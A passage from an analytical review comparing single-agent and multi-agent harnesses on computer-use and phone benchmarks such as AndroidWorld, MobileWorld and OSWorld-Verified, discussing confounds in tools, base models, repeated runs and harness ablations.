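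These figures exclude runs disrupted by a software fault in Anthropic's web-fetching tool, which affected the two structured harnesses most. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gain for Opus from 28 points to 14. The true effect may lie in between, since the fault could have occurred more often on questions that were hard anyway.

The larger problem is that the harnesses had different tools. ReAct had to navigate a web browser page by page, while both structured harnesses had a direct search tool and a text editor. That may explain why the single agent was also slower, averaging 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions, compared with 9 for the three-role team and 6 for planner-then-executor. Starace also ran every model with extended reasoning switched off. Extended reasoning lets a single agent plan before it acts, so switching it off may have made a separate planner more useful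 than it would normally be.

Models from other companies gained little from the three-role team, but Gemini did much better with planner-then-executor, which is a team of two by a strict definition. With this setup, Gemini answered 86% of the harder questions correctly, compared with about 69% as a single agent, and had the lowest cost per correct answer of any combination. The single agent and the planner-then-executor team again had different tools.

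Starace's results show that stronger models don't always gain less from a more elaborate harness, but they don't show that the extra agents caused the gains. The results are also hard to reconcile with the 45% threshold that Kim and colleagues proposed, because Opus gained 28 points from a starting accuracy of 56%.

### The AndroidWorld leaderboard

Results on the public AndroidWorld leaderboard appear to favour teams. According to Favreau and colleagues, on 9 November 2026 it listed five agentic systems at 100% (FluizAI, Kirk Engine, MobileRun, AGI-0 and agent-qa). The best end-to-end model, AutoGLM-Mobile, scored 80.2%, close to the human baseline of 80%.

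But the agentic category covers any system with several components, so it can include single agents as well as teams. M3A is a single agent, for example, yet it would not count as an end-to-end model because it makes a second call to review each step.

The base models also differ. AutoGLM-Mobile has 9 billion parameters, while MobileRun used GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available. When Zhang gave M3A, a single agent, and Minitap's team of agents the same recent model and extended limits, the team led by only 4 points, and M3A scored well above the best end-to-end model on the leaderboard.

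Scores also differ because of harnesses and training. MobileUseAgent scores 97.4% and is listed with Seed1.8, whose developer reports 70.7% for the model itself. The base model is apparently the same, but MobileUseAgent has no published description, so it is unclear how much of the 27-point gap comes from extra agents. AGI-0's developers trained its models on AndroidWorld tasks, and their own earlier report gives a score of 97.4%.

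Each of the five perfect scores comes from a single run. A system that solved each task 98% of the time, independently, would have about a 10% chance of solving all 116 in one run (0.98¹¹⁶). A developer who made several runs and submitted the best could therefore reach 100% with an imperfect system. The developers of Midscene.js, another agentic system, openly report how extra attempts raise its score, from 93.1% for one attempt to 95.7% for the best of two and 97.4% for the best of three.

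### Why more runs don't remove all the uncertainty

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that when the same agent repeated coding runs, its outputs began to differ within the first few percent of the generated tokens, and every difference changed the context for what the model wrote next. Similarly, on a phone, an early choice between a search box and a menu can lead to different series of screens.

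Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, but it can't make up for a small selection of apps. D'Oro and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on 387 phone scenarios, running each sampled version of a scenario 20 times. Even with thousands of runs, the confidence intervals for Claude and Gemini overlapped broadly, and those for individual apps were wide. Differences between apps were the main source of uncertainty.

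AndroidWorld has only 20 apps. Running a team and a single agent on it a hundred times each would show precisely which does better in those apps, but the result could differ in others. This matters especially for teams whose developers wrote rules to handle failures they saw in those apps.

### Newer and harder phone tests

MobileWorld has 201 longer phone tasks, which leave more room for agents' scores to differ. Favreau and colleagues cite a score of 51.7% for the best agentic framework in the original study. Qwen-UI-Agent, from Alibaba's work on models trained to operate screens, later reached 82.1%. GUI-Owl-1.5, the successor to GUI-Owl, scored 46.8% on MobileWorld, compared with 71.6% on AndroidWorld.

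On these figures, a trained model scores higher than the frameworks, which reverses the order on AndroidWorld. This comparison is no better as a test of extra agents, because the scores come from different times and base models. The closest comparison with a recent model is StateAct's. It showed a large gain on MobileWorld and a less certain one on OSWorld 2.0, but StateAct also added access to code.

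Small changes to a task can also make agents fail, even with a team or a stronger model. Favreau and colleagues note that performance drops substantially on AndroidReality, which alters AndroidWorld's tasks, and that ordinary success rates hide these drops. Gong and colleagues made five versions of each of 20 tasks: the original, one with the request in Chinese, one with different wording, one in a dark theme and one on a tablet. GUI-Owl-7B did not solve any task in all five versions, either alone or in Mobile-Agent-v3. The best system, with Gemini 3 Pro as planner and a 72-billion-parameter model as executor, solved three tasks in all five versions.

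### Improving the harness around one main agent

A developer with a strong model can also put the effort into ordinary code around a single loop. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, describe a desktop system of this kind from Huawei's openJiuwen team. Its main agent runs on Claude Opus 5 and chooses at each step between operating the screen and running code. The harness supports it in several ways:

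- It keeps only the last three screenshots and repeats the key facts about the task at the end of the context before every call.
- It counts the remaining actions and the unsaved edits in each window, and reminds the agent to save.
- If the same desktop action fails in the same way three times, the harness advises a different approach. After six such failures, it refuses to repeat the action.
- Before it clicks or types in a window, the harness brings that window to the front. The reply then states whether the action went through and includes a new picture of the window.

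None of this adds a model call to the main loop. The system scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's agent using the same model. Each system ran only once, but the 10.1-point gap is too large to be chance. Having a manager lowered Agent S2's score by about as much.

The extra 10 points may not all come from better tracking and checking. Both systems had a limit of 100 steps, but the openJiuwen team counted only screen actions, so its agent could run shell commands and read files without using up steps. The team also wrote most of the agent's working rules in response to failures it had observed, so the rules may suit OSWorld's programs particularly well.

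In the ablations on 93 tasks that use several programs, removing the reminders and other progress tracking lowered the score by 5.5 points when the agent kept every screenshot and by 6.6 when it kept only the latest. Without the checks on each action, the agent completed 2 fewer of 49 tasks, but neither failure came from a missing check. The checks saved money, because without them the agent had to ask for another look at the screen much more often. Removing them raised the cost of the tasks in GIMP, an image editor, by 57%. Each ablation ran only once, so the differences in score could be due to chance.

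The system also has one extra agent, which works before the main agent starts. It inspects the files and programs that the task names without changing them, selects written advice about those programs, and can end the task if it finds evidence that the request is impossible. Removing this agent, along with the advice it selects and an initial record of the computer's state, reduced the number of tasks solved from all 50 to 47. The system still recognised all 14 impossible tasks. Two of the three failures happened because the main agent lacked conventions that the written advice covers, such as which folder "the current directory" means. Code could have supplied that information without a second agent.
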